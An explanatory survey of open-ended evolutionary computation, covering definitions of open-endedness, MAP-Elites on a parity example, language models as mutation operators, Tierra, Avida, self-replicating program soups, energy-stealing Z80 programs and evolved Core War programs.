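# Environments for open-ended AI evolution: how they are built, what they have produced and what risks they show

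## What is open-ended evolutionary search, and what does its environment consist of?

Open-ended evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that aim to keep producing new and useful results instead of stopping at one best answer. The methods are modelled on biological evolution. A computer makes altered copies of existing programs, tests them, keeps some and makes the next round of copies from those. Much of the early work came from artificial life, a field that builds lifelike processes in software, where researchers wanted to explain the gap between evolution in nature and evolution in a computer. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, compare life on Earth to a single run of an algorithm that has kept producing new forms of life for billions of years. They point out that most evolutionary programs run for perhaps a couple of days before they settle on a solution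 or get stuck.

Each program or agent in such a population is a variant. The environment consists of the rules, resources, tasks and rivals that determine which variants survive.

### The loop, on one small program

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple test task in which a program receives four bits, `b1` to `b4`, and should return 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. A correct program adds the bits and returns the remainder after division by two, `(b1 + b2 + b3 + b4) mod 2`. There are only sixteen possible inputs, so a test can try them all. The number of right answers is the program's fitness, the measure of success that determines its chance of surviving and being copied.

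Suppose the search starts from `b1 + b2`, which is right on 6 of the 16 inputs. The search varies this program by copying it and changing one thing, for instance deleting the second term, which leaves `b1`. It then tests the copy, which is right on 8 inputs. It keeps the better of the two, so `b1` replaces its parent, and the process repeats.

This is a small example of ordinary optimisation. It has a fixed goal and a maximum score of 16, so the search is over once a program reaches that score. An open-ended search has to continue past that point, finding other useful functions and then functions that build on them.

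### Novel and learnable

"Carrying on" needs a stricter definition, because a random number generator also carries on. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, defines open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a system's outputs arrive one by one and tries to predict later ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable. In the notation used here, ℓ(t, T) is the observer's error in predicting output number T after seeing the first t outputs, and E is the average over random outcomes.

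- Novelty: for every t and every T > t there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, and something harder to predict still lies ahead.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the past makes any given later output easier to predict.

For example, a physics student who knows only Newton's work would find Maxwell's equations hard to foresee and quantum mechanics harder still, but each theory makes more sense after studying the earlier ones.

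Noise does not meet the definition because it lacks either lasting novelty or learnability. A television showing uniform static is learnable, because the observer's model gets closer and closer to the true distribution, but after that it offers nothing new. If someone keeps switching the set to random channels, each switch may bring novelty, but the sequence is not learnable, because past channels don't help predict the next. Repetition fails too. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a person reading every Wikipedia article on elliptic curve cryptography. The supply is finite, and once the reader has understood all of it, further reading brings no surprises.

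Under this definition, a search with a fixed goal can still be open-ended. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended for human players, although its self-play rewarded only winning, because experts kept meeting strategies they had not foreseen and could learn from. An observer who already knew perfect play and tracked only each version's win rate against it would find no novelty. The distinction between optimisation and open-ended search is therefore less sharp than the parity example suggests, and it depends on the observer and how long they watch.

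Researchers still disagree about the definition. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, holds that an open-ended system must retain its earlier innovations and elaborate on them, as well as produce surprises. It also objects that most definitions require researchers to choose in advance what they will measure, although novelty may appear in something they did not think to measure. This objection has some force against the definition from Hughes and colleagues, in which the observer must fix the error measure before seeing the system. They answer that an explicit observer at least makes open-endedness testable by experiment.

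### What the parts of an environment decide

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-scale system with all the usual parts. One language-model agent edits the source code of an optimiser, a program that searches for the lowest value of a mathematical function, while a second agent edits the instructions that both agents follow.

The most basic part of the environment is the language in which variants are written, because it determines what the search can find. If the parity language had addition but no remainder operation, the search could never reach 16. In genetic programming, the older practice of evolving code, researchers often had to choose the available functions, variables and control structures by hand for each new problem. Lehman and colleagues list this among the obstacles to its wider use. Yu and colleagues instead work with whole Python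 projects, including the neural network that steers the optimiser and the code that trains it.

A mutation operator makes the changed copy, and it determines which programs are one step apart. An operator that adds or removes single terms can turn `b1` into `b1 + b2` in one step, but it needs several steps to reach the correct program. The tasks or resources determine what a variant has to accomplish or obtain. For parity they are the sixteen inputs, and in other environments they are food, memory or processor time.

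The evaluator turns behaviour into a score, and the search can select only for what that score measures. An evaluator that tried just the eight inputs with `b4` = 0 would give full marks to `(b1 + b2 + b3) mod 2`, which is wrong on the other eight. Yu and colleagues score an optimiser by the fraction of the distance it covers from its starting value to the known optimum, so 0 means no progress and 1 means a perfect result. Thorough testing takes a lot of computing time, so each candidate trains for only 5 epochs (rounds of training) during the search, and the final one trains for 20.

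The archive determines which earlier variants can still become parents. Yu and colleagues keep theirs as a family tree and draw parents from it, favouring programs with high scores and few children. They took this rule from earlier work that includes the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code. Every program in the tree has some chance of being selected unless it crashes.

Last, the sandbox limits what a running variant can access. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolve programs for Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another. They cite the game's isolation as one of its advantages, because the programs are written in an artificial language for an artificial machine and cannot run anywhere else. Ordinary Python has no such barrier, so anyone evolving Python programs has to build one.

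### Why greedy selection gets stuck

The parity search above stopped at `b1`, with 8 points, and it is in more trouble than it looks. Any program that leaves out even one bit can score at most 8. Flipping the missing bit changes the right answer but not the program's output, so the program gets at most one of each such pair of inputs right. To do better it must use all four bits, and the programs on the way there score less: `b1 + b2` gets 6, `b1 + b2 + b3` gets 4 and `b1 + b2 + b3 + b4` gets 5. A greedy search, which keeps only improvements, throws every one of them away, though the last needs a single edit to become perfect. (A search that also accepted ties could drift out of the trap through programs such as `(b1 + b2) mod 2`, which scores 8 as well, but nothing in the score would point it that way.)

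A program like `b1` is at a local optimum, which means no small change improves it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) calls a problem deceptive when following the score leads away from the solution, and compares it to a Chinese finger trap, where a person must push their fingers further in to get them out. A stepping stone is a variant with a poor or middling score that later leads to a better variant, and it need not resemble the goal. Stanley and colleagues give the example of a precursor to wings that appears in a search for fast walkers but disappears because it does not increase walking speed.

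Lehman and Stanley's own remedy, an algorithm called novelty search, ignores the goal and selects whatever behaves differently from what came before. In a deceptive maze, it produced robots that reached the exit after significantly fewer evaluations than a search that rewarded getting closer. In a simulation of two-legged walking, its walkers went significantly further. In both tasks, simple behaviours soon run out and new ones tend to be more capable, and Lehman and Stanley say that the method will not solve every problem.

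### MAP-Elites on four cells

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, an algorithm that scores variants while also preserving stepping stones. The designer picks a few features in which solutions may differ and divides each into ranges, which forms a grid. MAP-Elites keeps the best variant found so far in each cell, and variants compete only with others in the same cell. If robots were scored on speed and the features were height and weight, the grid would keep both the fastest tall, light robot and the fastest short, heavy one.

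For the parity programs, one feature can be the number of bits a program reads, and the other can be whether it ever returns a number above 1. Two programs from the earlier search, `b1` with 8 points and `b1 + b2` with 6, fill two of the four cells. Each round has four steps.

1. Draw a program at random from the grid, say `b1 + b2`.
2. Mutate a copy. Here the mutation adds a term and gives `b1 + b2 + b3`.
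3. Measure the copy's score and its features. It scores 4, reads three bits and sometimes returns 2 or 3.
4. Place it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or if it beats the occupant. The cell is empty, so the program stays, with the lowest score in the grid.

Suppose the next round draws `b1` and changes it to `b2`. The new program also scores 8 and belongs in the same cell, but a tie does not displace the occupant, so `b2` is discarded. The third round draws `b1 + b2 + b3` and adds the missing bit. The result scores 5 and replaces the program in its cell, which scored 4. The fourth round applies "mod 2" to that sum. The grid then looks like this.

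| | Reads at most two bits | Reads three or four bits |
|---|---|---|
| Returns only 0 or 1 | `b1` (8) | `(b1 + b2 + b3 + b4) mod 2` (16) |
| Sometimes returns a larger number | `b1 + b2` (6) | `b1 + b2 + b3 + b4` (5) |

The winning line of descent scored 6, 4, 5 and then 16. The greedy loop could not have taken this route, because it would have rejected the drop from 6 to 4. The draws in this example are lucky, and a real run would waste most of its rounds.

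Some evidence suggests that the cells matter in harder cases. When Kumar and colleagues merged their whole grid into one cell, so that all Core War programs competed for a single place, the search did markedly worse, especially in later rounds. Mouret and Clune cite another experiment in which a search over all cells at once found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did, because a useful ancestor often came from a different cell. However, the designer chooses the grid's features and the number of cells is finite, so the search ends once each cell holds the best program it can. Lehman and colleagues use the term weak open-endedness for discovery that continues for a while and then levels off. With strong open-endedness, discovery would never level off, and in 2022 they knew of no algorithm that came close to this.

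### What language models changed

For most of the field's history, mutation was random, and random edits usually break a program. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) explains that nobody mutates code character by character because there are far too many possible edits. Genetic programming therefore swaps whole expressions or blocks, which keeps the code valid but seldom makes several changes that fit together. Lehman and colleagues replaced the random operator with a language model trained on changes programmers had made to real code and their notes on each change. They planted up to five bugs in the parity program (four wrong variable names and a remainder taken after dividing by three instead of two) and tested whether each operator could repair it in a single mutation. With all five bugs present, the random operator failed in every one of 100,000 trials. The language model,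 small even then at 300 million parameters, could fix all five at once. Such an operator works in an ordinary programming language and proposes edits that mostly run and often make sense. Later systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve scaled up the idea.

A language model can produce edits that run but vary little. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection and let a model mutate a program 300 times in a row, accepting every valid result. They counted the different program structures that appeared, treating two programs as the same if they differed only in details such as "left" and "right". In 87% of 150 such chains, the model produced fewer than 20 structures, while a classical random operator produced about 143 per chain. The results depended heavily on the prompt's wording, with a request for "exploratory modifications" averaging 140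 structures and one for "a small mutation" averaging 1.7. The choice of model also mattered, and versions with reasoning switched on varied their programs more. The experiment used one small language for steering an agent around a grid and measured the form of programs, not what they do, so it is unclear how far the result carries over to Python. Still, it is a good reason to pair a language model with an archive that protects variety.

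### Where selection comes from

Environments differ most in what does the selecting, and four sources cover nearly all of them.

Evolutionary search can select by survival instead of by a score. In Tierra, an early artificial-life world, pieces of machine code copied themselves and competed for processor time, and the successful ones were those that survived. *TerraLingua* applies similar pressure to language-model agents, which have limited lifespans, must gather energy and can reproduce. The texts they leave behind change the conditions for later agents.

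When variants compete, a variant's fitness depends on which opponents it meets, and those opponents may be improving too. In principle this keeps raising the standard indefinitely, but Lehman and Stanley report from earlier work that such contests may settle into mediocre stalemates or cycle through the same strategies, and that sometimes one side becomes so much better that neither can learn anything more from the other.

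Tasks can also come from a generator that produces new ones as the variants improve, ideally hard enough to teach something but easy enough to solve. POET, for example, evolves obstacle courses alongside the simulated walkers that must cross them. The generator's range then limits how varied the tasks can be.

A fixed benchmark, like the one Yu and colleagues use, makes results easy to compare between runs, but it also limits how far the search can progress. Many environments combine fixed tasks with other sources of selection. Organisms in Avida, a successor to Tierra, had to copy themselves to persist, but they also earned extra computing time for solving logic problems that the designers had set.

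## What evolves when programs only have to copy themselves?

Selection by survival needs only programs that copy themselves and too little room for all the copies. The idea is older than the field of artificial life. In 1953, Nils Aall Barricelli filled a row of 512 memory cells with numbers on an early computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) reports that each number copied itself into another cell at a distance equal to its value, and that collisions between copies could produce mutations. Groups of numbers appeared that spread only together, as did parasites that could spread only when a host was present.

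### Tierra: one memory for everyone

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) explains how Tierra was built. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, wanted selection to arise from the programs' own interactions because he thought criteria fixed by a designer could never be as creative. His programs run on a virtual computer, partly because he feared that code evolving on real machines might turn into viruses that nobody could eradicate. He gave his language only 32 instructions and no numerical addresses, to make random changes less destructive than they are in ordinary machine code. To jump to another piece of code, a program gives a short pattern of 0s and 1s, and the computer searches in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern (1110 for 0001).

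All programs share one block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Only the program that occupies a space can write to it, and each program can reserve one more space for its offspring. Any program can read or execute another's code. Programs take turns using the processor in small slices of time. When the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper begins deleting programs, usually the oldest first, though it deletes programs that keep producing errors sooner. Ray built in faults to create variation. The system flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, flips others at random throughout the memory, and occasionally executes an instruction slightly wrongly.

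Each run starts from one hand-written program of 80 instructions. The program finds the patterns that mark its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves that much memory. It then calls a routine that copies its code there one instruction at a time, and splits off the copy as an independent program. After about 400,000 executed instructions, roughly 375 of these programs fill the memory and the reaper starts operating.

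Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, and Ray traced how a single flipped bit could produce one. The pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying routine, and 1110 marks the end of the whole program. If the third digit of the first pattern flips, the program treats the start of its copying routine as its own end. It then measures itself at 45 instructions instead of 80 and produces offspring that lack the routine. These offspring cannot reproduce alone. But when one calls for a copying routine, the search continues past its own code into neighbouring memory. If a complete program lies within range (usually 200 to 400 instructions), the parasite runs that program's routine to copy itself. This does not damage the host directly, but the host then has to compete with a program that has little more than half as much code to copy.

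Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to the parasite. When Ray placed the parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and soon disappeared, whereas beside the original 80-instruction program it settled into a stable cycle with its host. Other parasites then evolved ways round the resistance. Ray also found hyper-parasites, complete programs that exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor time went into copying the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. The closely related population that remained gave rise to programs that could reproduce only in groups, and cheats later invaded those groups.

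Ray wrote none of these strategies and designed the first program only to copy itself. However, his rules let programs run each other's code, though not overwrite it. If the rules had also prevented programs from running each other's code, the 45-instruction program would have left no descendants.

### Avida: private memory and paid work

In Avida, each program has its own memory and virtual processor, so in the standard set-up it cannot use a neighbour's copying routine. It reproduces by reserving new memory, writing its code there and splitting in two. Programs that solve logic problems get extra processor time, which lets them copy themselves sooner, so Avida is only partly a world without goals.

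Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used this reward in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how a complex ability can evolve. The hardest of their nine logic functions was "equals", which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and returns 1 wherever they agree. Equals evolved in 23 of 50 populations when programs earned processor time for all nine functions, but in none of 50 when they earned it only for equals. Equals had evolved by reusing parts of the simpler functions, although no particular one of them was essential.

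The first programs able to compute equals differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but they also relied on many earlier ones, some of which were harmful when they appeared. A greedy search would have discarded the harmful mutations, as it discarded the four-bit sum in the parity example. Avida has no archive to protect such variants, so they persist only if the slower programs carrying them leave a few descendants before rivals crowd them out. In some lineages, they lasted long enough for a later mutation to make the damaged code useful.

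### Self-copying from random bytes

Ray and the designers of Avida wrote the first self-copying program by hand, which leaves open how copying could begin. One early answer was chance. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) reports that the computer scientist John Koza found self-copying programs in the language Lisp by random search and then evolved them further. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues from Google and the University of Chicago argued that interaction between programs could produce self-copying more readily than chance. They filled a "primordial soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In the programs' language, a variant of the deliberately minimal Brainfuck, ten of the 256 possible byte values are commands and nearly all the others do nothing.

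1. The computer draws programs in random pairs and joins each pair end to end into a tape of 128 bytes.
2. It runs the tape from the first byte. The commands move two heads along the tape, add or subtract 1, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and repeat loops. Code and data share the tape, so a running program can rewrite itself and its partner.
3. It cuts the tape in the middle and returns both halves to the soup.
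4. It changes a few bytes at random.

The computer never copies a whole program and never compares one program with another. Most pairings do nothing of interest, but eventually a loop may arise that copies a byte, moves both heads and starts again. One such loop from the experiments reads its own half from left to right and fills the other half from right to left. The copy comes out backwards, but it still works because the program is a palindrome. When a program like this is paired with an unrelated one, it overwrites the other program with a copy of itself.

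Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected takeovers by self-copying programs by compressing the soup, since a soup full of copies compresses far better than random bytes. Takeovers occurred within about 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. To test whether chance had put self-copiers in the soup at the start, the team stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 epochs and found takeovers in only three. When they planted a working self-copier at the start, it took over 22% of soups within 128 epochs. With no random mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings, about half of the long runs still ended in a takeover. The researchers concluded that self-copying arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other.

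Whether self-copiers arose depended strongly on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, self-copiers took over nearly every soup within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, none arose even after billions of executions. The shortest self-copier that the team could write in SUBLEQ took 60 bytes. A modified SUBLEQ allowed one of 25 bytes, but no self-copiers arose there either. Self-copiers spread quickly when the team planted them in either version of SUBLEQ, so both could sustain copying once it had started. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suspect that the length of the shortest self-copier matters a great deal but is not the whole explanation.

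Two of the same researchers have since revised the account of where the first self-copier comes from. Compression detects a self-copying program only after it has taken over, so it misses any that appear and die out. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a direct test that runs a program beside random partners over five generations and checks whether enough of its bytes survive in the same positions. They then counted how many programs each method went through before the first self-copier appeared.

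| Method | Programs tested, on average |
|---|---|
| Running programs in pairs | 5,000,000 |
| Random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random programs, bytes as frequent as those the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random programs, half of the bytes commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the commands | 94,000 |

Interaction is thus about six times as fast as blind chance, but random generation with well-chosen bytes is much faster still. Knierim and colleagues put the advantage of the last method over interaction at a factor of 25, which fits a count of interactions. Each interaction tests two programs, so the factor from the table is about 53. The fast methods use human knowledge. For example, the value 64 helps because it sets the two heads exactly one program length apart, so the copy lands in the right place. The choice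 of bytes also matters when changes are small. If the computer mutates one byte in a hundred each round, roughly the rate at which the soup changes itself early on, the last method needs about 990,000 programs, while uniformly random bytes need 440 million.

The new counts agree fairly well with the old control experiment. If one in 29 million random programs is a self-copier, about one in 220 fresh soups of 131,072 programs would contain one, and most of these self-copiers would die out. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used slightly different dialects, but it helps explain why only three in a thousand short runs produced a takeover.

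Self-copiers still need interaction to spread, because a program that mutates alone never overwrites its neighbours. Knierim and colleagues also cancelled any interaction that assembled long strings from pieces already copied in the soup. Unless this limit ruled out copying altogether, self-copiers still appeared, at worst somewhat later, but they no longer took over. In this language, then, the first self-copier can arise without smaller parts coming together first, and the parallel with the origin of life is weaker than it looked in 2024.

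### When solving a problem brings more chances to copy

In a soup where programs persist only by copying themselves, nothing selects for other kinds of computation. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added such selection without building in reproduction. Their programs are 32 random bytes of machine code for the Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s. The team spread 524,288 of them over 32 grids, called niches, and assigned each niche a polynomial such as n² + n. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so squares and cubes call for loops of additions.

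In each epoch a program has a 1 in 64 chance of getting a random new byte. The computer then pairs up programs, choosing a neighbour as the partner in 95% of draws and a program from any niche in the rest. It tests one member of each pair on three inputs between 0 and 15. If that program gets any of them wrong, the pair interacts 30% of the time. If it gets all three right, the probability is 1 − 0.3 × k/512, where k is the average number of instructions it ran and 512 is the limit. A correct program that finishes in 50 instructions interacts 97% of the time, and one that runs to the limit 70%. When a pair interacts, the computer joins, runs and separates the two programs as before. Passing the test does not copy a program, so a correct program without copying code is soon overwritten.

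Over a million epochs, copying and problem-solving consistently evolved together in the same programs, starting from random bytes. The first successful copiers were long chains of paired instructions that moved two bytes at a time and filled all 32 bytes. As they spread, they displaced programs that could calculate, so the number of solved polynomials fell. Copiers based on LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, later replaced them. This design needs only a few bytes, which leaves the rest for arithmetic.

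The compact copiers survive mutation better, so they also won in soups without polynomials, but more slowly. When Cicala and colleagues disabled LDIR and two related instructions, programs evolved a longer loop that copied one byte at a time. That loop reliably took over when there were polynomials to solve, but without them the takeover was still incomplete after ten million epochs. If anything, the comparison slightly understates the polynomials' influence, because switching off the tests also let every program interact at the full rate.

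Across 800 runs with penalties for running time from zero to more than twice the usual level, higher penalties went with shorter execution (a rank correlation of −0.61), mostly because programs acquired an instruction to halt once they had the answer. In a minority of runs, programs halted only during the test. The computer puts the test input in a particular register, so that register is nonzero in 15 of 16 tests, but it sets the register to zero before an interaction. Some programs came to use this difference to stop early in tests, where running longer was penalized, and to keep running in interactions, where they could overwrite a partner. They still solved the polynomial, so they weren't cheating, but other digital organisms have used similar cues to cheat on their tests.

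Populations solved the harder polynomials only when programs could move between niches. Isolated niches solved only straight-line functions such as 2n, and too much mixing also hurt. At the intermediate rate of 5%, solutions to easy polynomials spread to other niches and became starting points for harder ones. The researchers compared this with giving the entire population a single polynomial, which put 32 times as many programs on each task. Those populations solved at most 15 of the 32 polynomials, and partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference. With 100 runs of each setup, the connected niches did better in practically every pairing of one run against another (a Mann-Whitney U of 9,979 out of a possible 10,000). The researchers then traced a common line of descent through the niches and gave the whole population the same tasks in that order. This order worked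 markedly better on quadratic and cubic polynomials than one based on apparent difficulty, which suggests that the useful stepping stones differ from those a person would pick.

### When theft defeats itself

Programs in all of these soups reproduce by destroying other programs. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) asked whether any restraint could evolve there. They gave each of 16,384 random Z80 programs an energy budget. A program receives 24 units per epoch, can hold at most 255 and spends one on every instruction. Paired programs now run at the same time on their shared tape, and the one with more energy gets proportionally more turns.

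The researchers also added an instruction called STEAL, which takes energy from the partner. The program that runs it gets 80% of that energy, and the rest is lost. If copying uses 11 units of energy and each theft takes 16, the payoff formula of Jha and colleagues gives the following change in a program's energy after one meeting.

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | +13 | −3 |
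| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

Stealing energy is a prisoner's dilemma: a program gains more by stealing whatever its partner does, but two thieves end up worse off than two programs that leave each other alone. In the usual models of evolution, stealing wins when partners meet at random and remember nothing. In the Z80 soup, stealing stayed rare under those conditions. Thieves drained the energy that both partners needed to run, and a program that runs out of energy cannot finish copying itself. Programs that didn't steal built up reserves from one epoch to the next, which let them run faster in a later meeting. Jha and colleagues show one such program overwriting a thief before the thief had finished.

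The researchers tested simpler explanations. They switched mutation off in case it had kept breaking the theft code, but thieves still remained below 20% of the population. They also varied the efficiency of stealing from 25% to 95%, in case stealing had failed only because it wastes energy. The average share of thieves stayed between 17% and 21%, with no trend. Changing the amount taken per theft had a larger but irregular effect, and thieves averaged between 7.5% and 31% of the population.

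A simplified model suggests that whether thieves win depends on the order of events. If programs interact first and their new energy then decides which of them reproduces, thieves can turn stolen energy directly into offspring, and they take over. If energy from before the interaction decides, the stolen energy comes too late to count, and non-thieves win. When the order itself could evolve, non-thieves took over wherever mutual theft reduced total energy or left it unchanged, and they kept a substantial share even where it increased total energy. Ordinary evolutionary models fix this order in advance, which may be why they predict a different winner.

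Restraint also depends on how programs mix and whose energy is used to run instructions. When some places in the world received more energy than others, randomly mixed populations collapsed into simple, low-energy programs, and only populations whose programs interacted with their neighbours kept their energy and complexity. In another variant, the program with more energy always ran first, energy stopped arriving above a cap of 128 units, and each theft took a fixed 16 units. When instructions drew on the running program's energy, stealing spread through a large part of the population. Changing the rule so that they drew on the energy budget of the memory being accessed was enough to make sharing energy the dominant behaviour.

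In these results, "cooperation" means only copying without using STEAL, and a cooperative program still reproduces by writing over its partner. Something closer to working together appeared when the researchers rewarded programs with energy for computing sums. A program could add a constant to its own input, or add its partner's input to its own, which benefited both. Each program received 6 shares of energy if both chose the joint sum and 5 if both worked alone. If only one chose the joint sum, it received 2 and its partner received 7. Populations came to favour the joint sum, especially when free energy was scarce and programs met their neighbours. This was possible because each program could read its partner's input directly. Joint solutions became much rarer when programs had to evolve their own way of passing that input to each other.

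### Why the programs stay small

Ray hoped for something like the Cambrian explosion, the rapid spread of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. He reasoned that instruction sets like his can express any computation, so evolving code should be able to reach any level of complexity. That argument shows that complex programs are possible, but selection for copying often favours simpler ones. Shorter programs copy faster, which gives them an advantage in Tierra when every program gets an equal slice of time. Ray could offset this by giving longer programs more time. Even so, the adaptations he described in detail, from the 45-instruction parasite to the resistant 79-instruction hosts, mostly concern which programs copy which others.

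The later soups fix the length of a program at 64 bytes or fewer, so copying code takes up space that other functions could use. Cicala and colleagues measured the effect by having the computer do the copying, which freed all 32 bytes of each program for arithmetic. That version solved more of the harder polynomials. Programs that had to evolve their own copying reached the same solutions by more varied routes, but the variety gave them no advantage in solving the polynomials. Evolved reproduction is therefore a drawback for anyone who mainly wants to solve problems, but it is useful for showing how reproduction itself can change.

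Some of these limits can change. With 64 niches instead of 32, programs of the same 32-byte length evolved solutions to sixth-degree polynomials. Seventy years earlier, Barricelli had found a similar effect: worlds with a single collision rule stopped evolving, while worlds with different rules in different patches stayed active for longer. Both results suggest that a varied environment prolongs the search, but showing that it keeps producing anything new would require measures of lasting novelty. The polynomials also all came from a list that the researchers wrote before the run began.

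## What evolves when programs are selected for beating one another?

Competition can give programs problems that no researcher listed in advance, but those problems can run out. In August 1961 Victor Vyssotsky, Robert Morris and Douglas McIlroy created a game called Darwin at Bell Labs, in which players loaded small machine-code programs into a shared memory to fight each other. After a few weeks Morris wrote a program that nobody could beat, which ended the game. A contest between programs keeps producing new programs only while the current winner has a weakness that a person or a search process can find.

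### Core War

Core War, which D. G. Jones and A. K. Dewdney released in 1984, is a later game of the same kind. Two or more programs share a block of memory called the core and take turns executing one instruction each. In the experiments described below, the core has 8,000 places, each holding one instruction. The core is circular, so place 7,999 sits next to place 0. Programs normally give addresses as distances from the instruction they are running, so the same code works wherever it starts.

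Players write the programs in Redcode, a small assembly language. MOV copies an instruction, ADD adds numbers, JMP moves execution to another instruction and SPL starts a second process, so the program runs in two places at once. DAT only holds data, and any process that tries to execute it ends. A program dies when its last process ends. Tierra prevented programs from writing to each other's space, but in Core War any program can write anywhere in memory. The usual way to kill an opponent is therefore to copy a DAT into its code and wait for the opponent to execute it.

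The Dwarf is one of the oldest Core War programs, and a modern version has four lines.

```
0   ADD #4, 3     add 4 to the number stored in line 3
1   MOV 2, @2     copy line 3 to the place that number points to
2   JMP -2        go back to line 0
3   DAT #0, #0    the bomb, which also holds the number
```

The number starts at 0 and gives the bomb's distance from line 3. On the first pass it becomes 4, so the Dwarf drops its bomb at place 7. On the next pass the bomb lands at 11, then at 15, and so on around the core. Because 8,000 is divisible by 4, the circuit ends at place 3, where the bomb harmlessly overwrites itself, and no bomb lands on the three working lines. One circuit takes 6,000 instructions and hits any opponent that occupies four or more places in a row.

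Copying is another basic strategy. The shortest copier, the Imp, is the single instruction `MOV 0, 1`, which copies itself one place ahead. The process then executes the copy, and so travels round the core indefinitely. An Imp is hard to hit, but it rarely kills, because an opponent whose code it overwrites usually starts running Imp code and survives. Larger copiers use SPL to start a process in every copy they make, so an opponent has to stop every process.

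A scanner compares places in the core, treats a difference as a sign that something is there, and attacks that spot. Players call bombers, copiers and scanners "stone", "paper" and "scissors" because each tends to beat one of the others. Copiers can spread faster than a bomber destroys them, scanners can find and destroy copiers, and scanners waste attacks on a bomber's scattered bombs. None of these strategies is best against every opponent, so the game is a good test of what selection by combat produces.

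### One new champion at a time

Biologists use the name Red Queen for the idea that a species has to keep adapting just to hold its place among competitors that are adapting too. The name comes from *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay where she is. Digital Red Queen, the system Kumar and colleagues built with Core War, creates a simple form of this pressure.

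1. Start with one program. In the main experiment, a person wrote it.
2. Search for a program that does well in battle against it. The best one found becomes a champion.
3. In the next round, search for a program that does well in a battle against both of them.
4. Continue in this way, adding each new champion to the opposition and leaving all the earlier ones as they are.

Kumar and colleagues stripped down existing methods of self-play, in which a system trains against versions of itself, to isolate the effect of a growing set of opponents. They don't present their method as a new algorithm.

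The search within each round uses MAP-Elites and begins with all the earlier champions. It sorts programs into a grid by the number of processes they start and the number of different places in the core that they use. GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model from OpenAI, is the mutation operator, and it either writes a new program or modifies an existing one to make it stronger. Its prompt includes a Redcode manual and example programs. Larger models did not significantly improve the results in early trials. A program may have up to 100 instructions, and its score is an average over 20 battles from random starting positions.

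A battle between N programs lasts T steps and distributes N points in total. At each step, the programs still alive share N/T points equally:

fitness of program i = Σ (N/T) × Aᵢ(τ) / Σⱼ Aⱼ(τ), summed over the steps τ = 1 to T,

where A is 1 if a program is alive at that step and 0 if it is dead. The experiments use T = 80,000. Suppose that two programs fight and one dies at step 20,000. Until then they share 2/80,000 of a point per step, which gives each of them 0.25. The survivor collects the full amount for the remaining 60,000 steps, which is another 1.5. It finishes with 1.75, and the loser has 0.25. If the loser had held out until step 60,000, the result would have been 1.25 to 0.75, so the formula rewards both early kills and late deaths. If both programs live to the end, each scores 1.

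The formula doesn't account for which program destroyed another. If three programs fight and one destroys another at step 20,000, the two survivors each finish with a score of 1.375, even if one of them never attacked. When a battle contains many earlier champions, a program can therefore gain just by surviving while the others destroy one another.

### Specialists are easier to evolve than all-rounders

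Kumar and colleagues first ran a single-round search against each of 294 human-written programs. Each search lasted 1,000 iterations and started without the human program's code. The results show what the language model could do alone and what it could do with the search.

| | Share of the 294 human programs |
|---|---|
| One program from the model, no search: beats | 1.7% on average |
| Eight programs from the model, no search: at least one beats | 22.1% |
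| All the evolved specialists together: at least one beats | 89.1% |
| All the evolved specialists together: at least one beats or ties | 96.3% |
| One evolved specialist: beats or ties | 27.9% on average |

The model was poor at writing winning Core War programs on its own, and selection made up for much of that. But the table doesn't separate the effect of evolution from the effect of making more attempts, because it compares eight programs with 294 searches of 1,000 iterations each. The last two rows are a fairer comparison with each other. For nearly every human program, the search found a program that at least drew with it, but a typical winner lost to almost three-quarters of the human programs. Evolving against one fixed opponent mostly produced programs suited to that opponent.

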